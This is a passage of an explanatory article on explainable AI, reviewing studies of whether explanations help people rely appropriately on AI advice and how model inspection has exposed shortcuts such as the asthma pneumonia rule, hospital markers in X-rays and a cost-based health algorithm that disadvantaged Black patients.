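| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 75% | 60% | 68% |
| Persuasive explanations | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Informative explanations | 85% | 40% | 80% |

Her accuracy rises with both the persuasive and the informative explanations. But the persuasive ones make her worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, she accepts right advice 15 points more often than wrong advice, and with the persuasive ones the gap is only 5 points. Her accuracy still rises by four points, only because she accepts more advice of both kinds and most of it is right. If the network got worse and was right only half the time, she would score 57.5% without explanations, 52.5% with the persuasive ones and 72.5% with the informative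 ones.

Even with informative explanations, she only matches the 80% that the network would score with nobody checking it. To beat a network with accuracy *p*, she would have to be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. That threshold is four here, and it would be nineteen if the network were right 95% of the time.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Acceptance rates alone measure all three imperfectly. If an officer never looks at the network's recommendations and judges 70% of applicants correctly, whether or not the network does, she will agree with 70% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. She will therefore seem good at telling right advice from wrong, even though she never looked at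 it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measured reliance on AI advice. Ten used a method that avoids this problem. Participants decide on their own, then see the advice and decide again. The researchers count how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice, and how often people with a correct first answer keep it when the advice is wrong.

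### The average effect is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles that measured how often people made the right decision in tasks with a correct answer. To compare results across tasks, Haag divided each difference in average accuracy by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies between individuals.

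| People with AI advice and explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| people with no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| people with AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that the average person with explained advice scores higher than about 70% of people working alone. An effect of 0.09 means that the same person scores higher than about 54% of people given the advice without explanations. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

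An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), had already suggested this. It covered only nine articles and estimated the effect of adding explanations to advice at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Four years of further experiments narrowed the interval but barely changed the estimate.

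Even 0.09 may overstate the effect. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups, whom they excluded afterwards and whether they might have reported only some results. Among studies that compared explained advice with advice alone, the effect was 0.05 where the risk was low, 0.11 where there were some concerns and 0.28 where the risk was high. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowered the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero.

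Only four of the 33 studies in the 27 articles had a high risk of bias, so the figure of 0.28 rests on little evidence. The pattern also reversed in comparisons with people who had no support, where the low-risk studies found the larger effect (0.62 against 0.37). But a lender deciding whether to add explanations to an existing system needs the comparison with advice alone, and the low-risk studies found almost no effect there.

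The type of explanation made no clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these estimates were too uncertain to rank the three. Haag suspects that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type, though the meta-analysis did not test this.

An average gain in accuracy also cannot show whether explanations helped people judge the advice or only persuaded them to accept more of it. If the advice in most of these studies was better than the participants' own judgement, persuasion alone would have produced a small positive effect. Researchers can tell the two apart within an individual experiment by examining right and wrong advice separately.

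### A readable model and an overlooked mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model they saw had either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between the groups must have come from how the model was presented.

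In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, and those with a model then went through these steps for twelve new ones:

1. They saw the apartment's features and guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw the model's prediction.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

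People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, so it was the most understandable version by the test of forward simulation. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden, even though following the model more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate. People who could see coefficients were also less likely to correct the model's wrong prices for the two odd apartments.

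Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload made people studying the coefficients overlook an apartment's unusual features. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartment had an unusual layout. With the note, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model about as well as people who could not. This supports the overload explanation, though such a direct warning might also have helped for other reasons. The result also shows that people could use the information about the layout once they noticed it.

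The experiments also suggest that readable models do not always help. The researchers later reanalysed the first two experiments and found that people who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients did worst on several measures, including the accuracy of their own price estimates. A lender that shows its loan officers every curve of a large additive model may give them more to read without helping them decide. However, the participants were members of the public, and an experienced valuer might have noticed the extra bathroom at once.

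### Can the person and the AI together beat both?

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these studies, the AI alone would have done better than the people it helped. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people helped by the AI 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is much more accurate than people, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by getting them to copy the AI's answers.

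Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that each had more chance to correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions. Some came from the AI and some from human experts.

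On all three tasks, people helped by the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The reviews had only two possible answers, so participants who rejected wrong advice chose the right one. Suppose the AI is right more often than wrong, and explanations increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice without changing overall accuracy. Acceptance of wrong advice must then rise by more percentage points than acceptance of right advice, and by four times as many if the AI is right 80% of the time. If the results are taken at face value, the explanations made participants slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong.

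Bansal and colleagues had tried to prevent overreliance on the AI. In a pilot study, highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer increased overreliance, and highlighting the words for both answers increased it less. They therefore designed an adaptive explanation that highlighted the words for one answer when the AI was confident and for both when it was not. This may have moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

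### Experiments since 2025

Newer studies have found similar problems. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) tested three models that use a student's past successes and failures to predict how she will do on the next task. Two were interpretable and displayed an estimate of the student's ability in each skill. The third was a neural network that gave only predictions.

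Khalid and colleagues first let the models themselves choose which tasks to give simulated students. With the interpretable models, students mastered the material after about six tasks, close to the best possible result. With the neural network, they needed a median of 14, and in 24% of cases the network stopped teaching too early.

Twelve university teachers then used the models' output to choose the tasks. The subject was space travel for camels, so the teachers couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They rated the interpretable models as more trustworthy than the neural network and easier to use, at about 60 points out of 100 compared with 50. But their students learned no faster. The median number of tasks was eight with one interpretable model and seven with the other two models. Teachers also stopped too early in 16% of cases with one of the interpretable models, compared with 3% with the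 neural network.

The teachers' own judgement seems to have made up for the neural network's poor choices. When they used the network, they more often picked the best option, a task that trained both skills at once, even though nothing on the screen recommended it. Twelve teachers are too few to show that interpretable models make teaching worse. The study is better evidence that people's ratings of a model are a poor guide to how well they will use it.

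In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, and half the participants also saw a written explanation. These were the results:

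| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

With explanations, people accepted right advice more often, and this change was probably not due to chance. They also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three points, from 62% to 65%. If explanations had made people five points more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong, accuracy would have risen by 2.5 points, so persuasion alone could explain nearly all of the gain. Mishra and colleagues likewise found no reliable sign that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently.

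By Haag's measure, this effect is about 0.25, well above the average of 0.09, which would have been a gain of about one percentage point in this experiment. Researchers can thus correctly report that explanations improve decisions without showing that explanations help people catch errors. Participants would have done better by accepting everything, which would have scored 75%. Such results are common. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

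The same experiment tested another kind of transparency by also showing some participants the separate verdicts the model reached from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. When the verdicts agreed, people who saw them accepted right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made no difference. The researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was equally reliable in both cases, but people treated agreement as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from one model and could share its mistakes.

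### When explanations lower overconfidence

Explanations had a clearer benefit in an experiment where people decided which cases to hand over to the AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes a study of 149 German estate agents, who estimated the listing prices of four apartments and could delegate any of them. They did not see the AI's estimates before choosing, so a particular estimate could not persuade them. Before they began, half the agents saw SHAP graphs showing how each feature, such as living space, generally affected the AI's estimates.

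Agents without the graphs expected 54% of their own estimates to fall within 10% of the listing price, but only 11% did. Agents who saw the graphs expected 44%, and 14% did. The small rise in accuracy could have been due to chance, so the main change was that agents became less overconfident. Those who saw the graphs also delegated 54% of the apartments, compared with 41% for those who didn't, and the average error over all the apartments fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

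The AI alone had an average error of about €114,000, so almost anything that made agents delegate more would have helped. But the graphs also seem to have helped agents choose which apartments to delegate. The average error on the apartments they kept fell by 39%, although they had not become noticeably better at estimating prices. For one apartment, each agent had to choose whether to delegate before seeing any details, and in that situation the graphs did not reduce the error on the apartments they kept. This is consistent with agents using the details to recognise cases they would get wrong, though the difference between the two situations was only marginally significant.

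Further analyses suggest that the graphs helped mainly when they showed agents that the AI reasoned differently from them. An agent who finds that the AI gives more weight to location than she does may start to doubt her own method. This doubt was useful because the agents were far too confident and the AI was better than they were. If the AI had been worse, or the agents too modest, losing confidence could have led to worse decisions.

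### When an answer is cheap to check

Mishra and colleagues think their explanations failed to expose errors because these described how the system had reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. They cite Fok and Weld's 2024 article *In Search of Verifiability*, which suggests that transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer. If the lender's system shows the officer only that late payments added 20 points to an applicant's risk, she has nothing to check, but if it shows her the line in the bank statement where a late payment appears, she can see whether the payment was really late.

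Checking also takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. If *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *r* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from accepting wrong advice and *c* the cost of the check, then checking pays when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches 90% of errors, and each undetected error costs $100. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × $100 = $18 on average. If reading the whole file takes $25 of the officer's time, she does better to accept the advice without checking it. If an explanation directs her to the relevant line and lowers the cost of checking to $4, she should check. An explanation as long and difficult as the file would not lower the cost, so it would not change her decision.

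Raees and Papangelis describe research, including work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. They rely on it less blindly when a mistake would matter to them, as in an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a stranger's tweet. Harder tasks tend to increase overreliance. On this account, overreliance is partly a sensible response to the effort of checking, so a lender could reduce it by making checks easier or by rewarding loan officers who catch errors.

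It also implies that people will check less as AI improves. If the advice in the example were wrong only 2% of the time, a check would be worth $1.80, which is less than even the $4 check costs. People would then follow a larger share of the wrong advice, so overreliance by that measure would rise, although total errors might be much lower.

Some answers are hard to check at the time of the decision. A person can follow a proposed route through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit, but a loan officer can't look up today whether an applicant will repay over the next five years. An explanation can help the officer verify the inputs, such as the payment record, or notice that the case is unusual, as the note about the odd apartments did, but the officer still can't verify the prediction itself.

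### When people must decide first

Another approach makes people think before they can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied such designs, which they call cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think*. For example, a lender could require the officer to enter her own decision before she sees the recommendation. According to Mishra and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort. Raees and Papangelis also list it among the methods that improve appropriate reliance, but they list explanations based on features or similar examples as having no effect.

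The third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gives some support to this approach. Participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model, then revised their estimate. People who could see the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than similar groups had in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the apartment's odd layout before they saw the model. But the researchers did not randomly assign participants across the three experiments, so other differences could have contributed.

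Asking participants for a first decision may also have affected the evidence on explanations. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included experiments that collected one to measure changes of mind, so participants had already thought about the case before they saw any advice. In ordinary use, a recommendation often appears together with the case, and overreliance may be worse than these experiments suggest. Participants were also mostly novices in 20 of the 22 papers, and someone with years of experience may make a better first judgement and have more reason to keep it.

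The extra effort doesn't always improve decisions, because people who become more sceptical may also reject more correct advice. Suppose the loan officer handles 200 applications, with correct advice on 160 and wrong advice on 40. When she has to decide first, her acceptance of wrong advice falls from 60% to 40%, which prevents eight errors. If her acceptance of correct advice also falls from 75% to 70%, she makes eight new errors. Her accuracy stays at 68%, and the extra minute per application adds more than three hours of work.

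A study that measured only overreliance would find that it had fallen by a third, but would miss any change in underreliance. This is a real risk, because 13 of the 22 papers measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. Trading overreliance for underreliance could still be worthwhile where accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, as when a doctor accepts an AI's mistaken all-clear and misses a tumour. Where the two errors are about equally harmful, the officer's three hours are wasted.

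Slowing people down is not enough. Mishra and colleagues made every participant look at each car for at least 20 seconds, and people still accepted about 60% of the wrong advice. People would have less work if they had to think harder only when the advice was most likely to be wrong, but that requires a signal that predicts errors. Bansal and colleagues tried using the AI's confidence to decide when to show both sides, without a significant gain. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, but someone would first have to establish that conflicts predict mistakes.

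## What hidden faults has inspection revealed?

Developers also use explanations to look for faults in a model before it goes into service. The best-known fault found this way comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s, which trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program that learned if-then rules produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

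The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Caruana and colleagues report that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), attributes this explanation to the doctors, qualifies it with "probably", and adds that asthmatics may notice breathing trouble sooner. Neither account describes a check against admission records. If the doctors were right, a hospital that followed the rule would send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

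The team decided not to use the neural networks. It knew several ways to remove the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but it could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe. The team inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule because another model had found it in the same data, but nobody ever saw the rule inside a network. The inference is strong because logistic regression had learned the pattern too. The team chose logistic regression because it could see the negative weight on asthma in that model and correct it.

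Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The earlier learned rules had not included these last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got care earlier, but they wanted this investigated before anyone changed the model.

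Ordinary testing would not have found the fault, because the 4,352 test patients came from the same data as the training patients. The asthmatics among them had received the same prompt care, so the asthma term made the predictions more accurate. The term would have harmed patients only once hospitals acted on the predictions.

### Editing a term

An expert can repair this fault by hand in an additive model. Suppose the asthma term is −0.4 in log-odds and everything else about a patient adds up to −2.1. The total is −2.5, a predicted risk of 7.6%, so a hospital that admits patients above 10% sends her home. If the expert sets the term to zero, her predicted risk rises to 10.9%, and if the expert sets it to, say, +0.5, it rises to 16.8%, so the hospital admits her in both cases.

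The +0.5 has to come from medical knowledge, because the data do not show what happens to asthmatics who get ordinary care. Choosing zero is also a judgement, since it treats asthma as harmless, which the doctors did not believe. The usual test can't be used to check the repair. The edited model will probably score slightly worse on the test patients, because asthma was associated with a lower death rate among them.

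Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data and retraining does not solve the problem, because the 46 features include wheezing, which a retrained model could use to pick out many of the same patients. He recommends keeping features like asthma and editing what the model learns from them. The wheezing term may still carry some of asthma's effect, so the expert should also look at related terms.

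Reading the asthma term reveals the pattern, but whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the prediction is for. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside needs to know how many patients will survive with the care they actually receive. The unedited model predicts this, while the edited one would overstate deaths among asthmatics. The hospital has a different problem, because its decision changes the care that made the prediction true.

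### The hospital instead of the lungs

An image network has no labelled terms for a doctor to check, such as one for asthma, and it can use anything in the picture. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

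A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new pictures from the two together. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital is no help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733, and it scored 0.815 on pictures from a third hospital system, in Indiana. To test whether the hospital was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources:

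| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Training on the uneven set made the network look much better at the hospitals its training data came from, but perform worse at others. This is good evidence that it had learned to recognise the hospital.

The study's heat maps are weaker evidence because they come from a second network, trained to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the pictures from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps show that the token reveals the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Covering the token would not have helped much, because in a sample of NIH pictures, nearly three quarters of the regions were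 each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

Testing in Indiana exposed this fault, which testing on new patients from the same two hospitals would not have revealed. However, the Indiana pictures included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 has a wide 95% interval, from 0.745 to 0.885.

Early networks for detecting COVID-19 had an even easier shortcut. Their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the answer perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way and drew saliency maps. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, the image edges and the shoulders.

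DeGrave and colleagues then edited the pictures to test whether the regions highlighted by the maps affected the output. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most about four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds.

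The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from other hospitals. A developer could have learned from that test that something was wrong, but not what. The test also would not have exposed shortcuts that work in more than one place. In both of the datasets that DeGrave and colleagues used, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays, so some of the remaining performance may have come from positioning rather than signs of disease.

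A shortcut that works at every hospital can go unnoticed when a network is tested at new ones. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could do well at any hospital but miss the collapsed lung in emergency patients who have not yet had a tube inserted.

### A tag on one horse picture in five

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used an older method that summarises small patches of the picture. They were almost equally good at ranking horse pictures above the rest, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

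The neural network's heat maps marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled it a horse.

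The benchmark's test pictures carried the same tags, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test sets often share the misleading cues in the training data, so average accuracy stays high. Horse photographs from another source would probably have lowered the older classifier's score, but a low score would not have shown that the tag was the cause.

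### Repairs to image models

Removing a shortcut from a neural network is harder than editing an asthma term, because no single number holds it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a preprint from the company Goodfire, describe one method. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify misleading concepts in a network that reads chest X-rays, then trained the network with an added penalty:

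loss = task loss + λ × average of (effect of the concept on the output)²

The network can still represent the concept, but the loss rises if the concept influences the diagnosis. Fel and colleagues measured accuracy in the group where the network did worst, which may be the patients who have a disease without the cue that normally accompanies it. They report that the repair raised this accuracy to its maximum. But this is a company's report on its own method, in a dataset arranged so that the cue and the diagnosis went together. It shows that the repair can work once the method has found the cue, but not how often the method would find one in a hospital's own data.

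*RoentMod* (2025) uses a generator to edit a chest X-ray while keeping the patient's anatomy. A developer can alter one finding and see whether the model's other diagnoses change when they should not. The results suggest that leading diagnostic models may rely on shortcuts. *RoentMod* also argues that earlier tools could identify a shortcut but could not measure its effect on performance or reduce it during training. The edited images are meant to do both.

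Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each look for one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 pictures from the others, a model could use that cue as a shortcut. The study found both cues in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers automatic checks to run before training. These checks can prevent faults, but a dataset that passes them may still contain a cue that nobody thought to check for.

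### Faults planted on purpose

Published discoveries do not show how often inspection misses a fault. To measure that, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. Each cue always appeared with one label. They added the cue to new pictures and counted how often the network switched to that label. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

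They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned that the model might rely on a misleading cue. These were the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
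|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept vectors (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than those who saw no explanation. But their rating of 3 was the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject the model conclusively. Among those who were warned, only the group with concept scores rejected it.

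*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown cues, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some may be effective. The two papers can both be right, because an explanation may contain traces of a fault that a person looking at it does not recognise.

### Why people miss a cue they do not suspect

A heat map can highlight a tag only if the picture contains one. If a cue appears in a share *s* of the pictures, the chance that *n* pictures chosen at random include no example of it is

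(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

About one in five horse pictures has the tag, so someone who looks at ten has an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If the tag were in one picture in a hundred, someone who looked at fifty would have a 61% chance of missing it. A person who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can look directly at pictures that have it.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from faulty and normal networks on pictures without the cue. When the cue was the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four heat-map methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical. The maps differed, but a developer usually has no normal network to compare a faulty one with. The maps also cannot highlight the tag, because it is not in these pictures.

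In pictures with the tag, heat maps often highlighted it even when the network did not use it, so a developer who took every highlighted tag as a fault would raise many false alarms. To find out whether the tag affects the network's output, she has to remove it or add it to other pictures and run the network again, as in the horse and COVID-19 studies. She will do that only if she thinks of the tag as a possible cause.

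Concept vectors gave fewer false alarms, but they detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested for them specifically. They missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it, and heat maps missed it too. Blur has no outline to recognise, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can use cues in medical images that people cannot see.

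The doctors in the pneumonia project had an easier task than a radiologist reading a heat map. Asthma appeared in the rule, so they did not have to suspect it in advance, and they already knew it was dangerous. A radiologist who sees a bright corner on a heat map has to work out what the network is responding to, and then whether it has anything to do with the disease.

Searching all the heat maps together can reveal faults that nobody already suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that sorts heat maps into groups with similar patterns. For horses, it found four groups: a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. It also revealed a fault in the neural network, the better of their two classifiers. The network labelled some aeroplane pictures based on the padding that the software had added at the borders to make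 them square. This padding was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault.

A person still has to interpret each group, and may interpret it wrongly. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) proposes treating the interpretation as a hypothesis. In its prototype for medical images, a general-purpose model that handles both images and text uses the written explanation to score parts of an image, and the researchers compare those scores with the black box's output. A mismatch gives the developer a reason to investigate further, because either the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or the general-purpose model has failed to apply it.

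## What has inspection shown about unequal treatment?

The asthma term and the copyright tag would have made their models' predictions wrong when the models were used in a new setting. A model can also predict exactly what its developers trained it to predict and still treat people unequally, because they chose the wrong quantity. Such a quantity is called a proxy label, something measurable used in place of what matters.

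### Costs in place of illness

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing time and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

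The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They also had the software's inputs, its outputs and its label, which outsiders rarely get. Nothing in their analysis required them to read the formula that turned inputs into scores. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill the following year:

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, white]

Here *H* is a measure of health and *R* is the risk score. The two sides were not equal. At the 97th percentile of *R*, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on who gets to see a doctor, so the laboratory results are important supporting evidence. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher blood pressure.

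When Obermeyer and colleagues made the same comparison for costs, the gap almost disappeared. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. The gap was small because the developers had trained the software to predict medical spending, which it did about equally well for both groups. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

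Suppose each chronic illness leads to $3,000 of spending on a white patient and $2,400 on a Black patient. A model that predicts spending perfectly would then predict $12,000 for a white patient with four illnesses and for a Black patient with five, so more accurate spending predictions would not remove this disparity.

Inspecting the software could not show why less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Lack of insurance can't be the reason, since everyone in Obermeyer and colleagues' study was insured. For possible explanations, they turned to other research on barriers such as transport and work, on trust, and on how doctors perceive Black patients. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was also Black.

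To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs with different labels, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
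| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable by ordinary performance measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients above the cut-off, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill.

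The doctors who made many of the final choices did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

These are facts about scores, illness and money, and calling them unjust requires a further premise about the programme's purpose. Its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and by that standard the gap is clearly an error. A manager who only wanted to cut spending could accept every number and see nothing to correct. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because saving money is part of the aim. But they point out that care-management programmes do not lower total costs. These programmes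 mainly prevent medical crises, which favours a label based on health.

### Pain that the standard grade missed

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays. Among patients with the same grade, Black patients report more pain on average than white patients. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

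Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, trained a neural network to predict a patient's reported pain from the X-ray. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the training data held 25,049 observations of 2,877 people who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it, and that the researchers evaluated the network on 1,295 others. The choice of label was again decisive, because a network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would have learned to overlook whatever they overlook.

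The researchers measured the racial gap with a regression:

pain = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × severity + error

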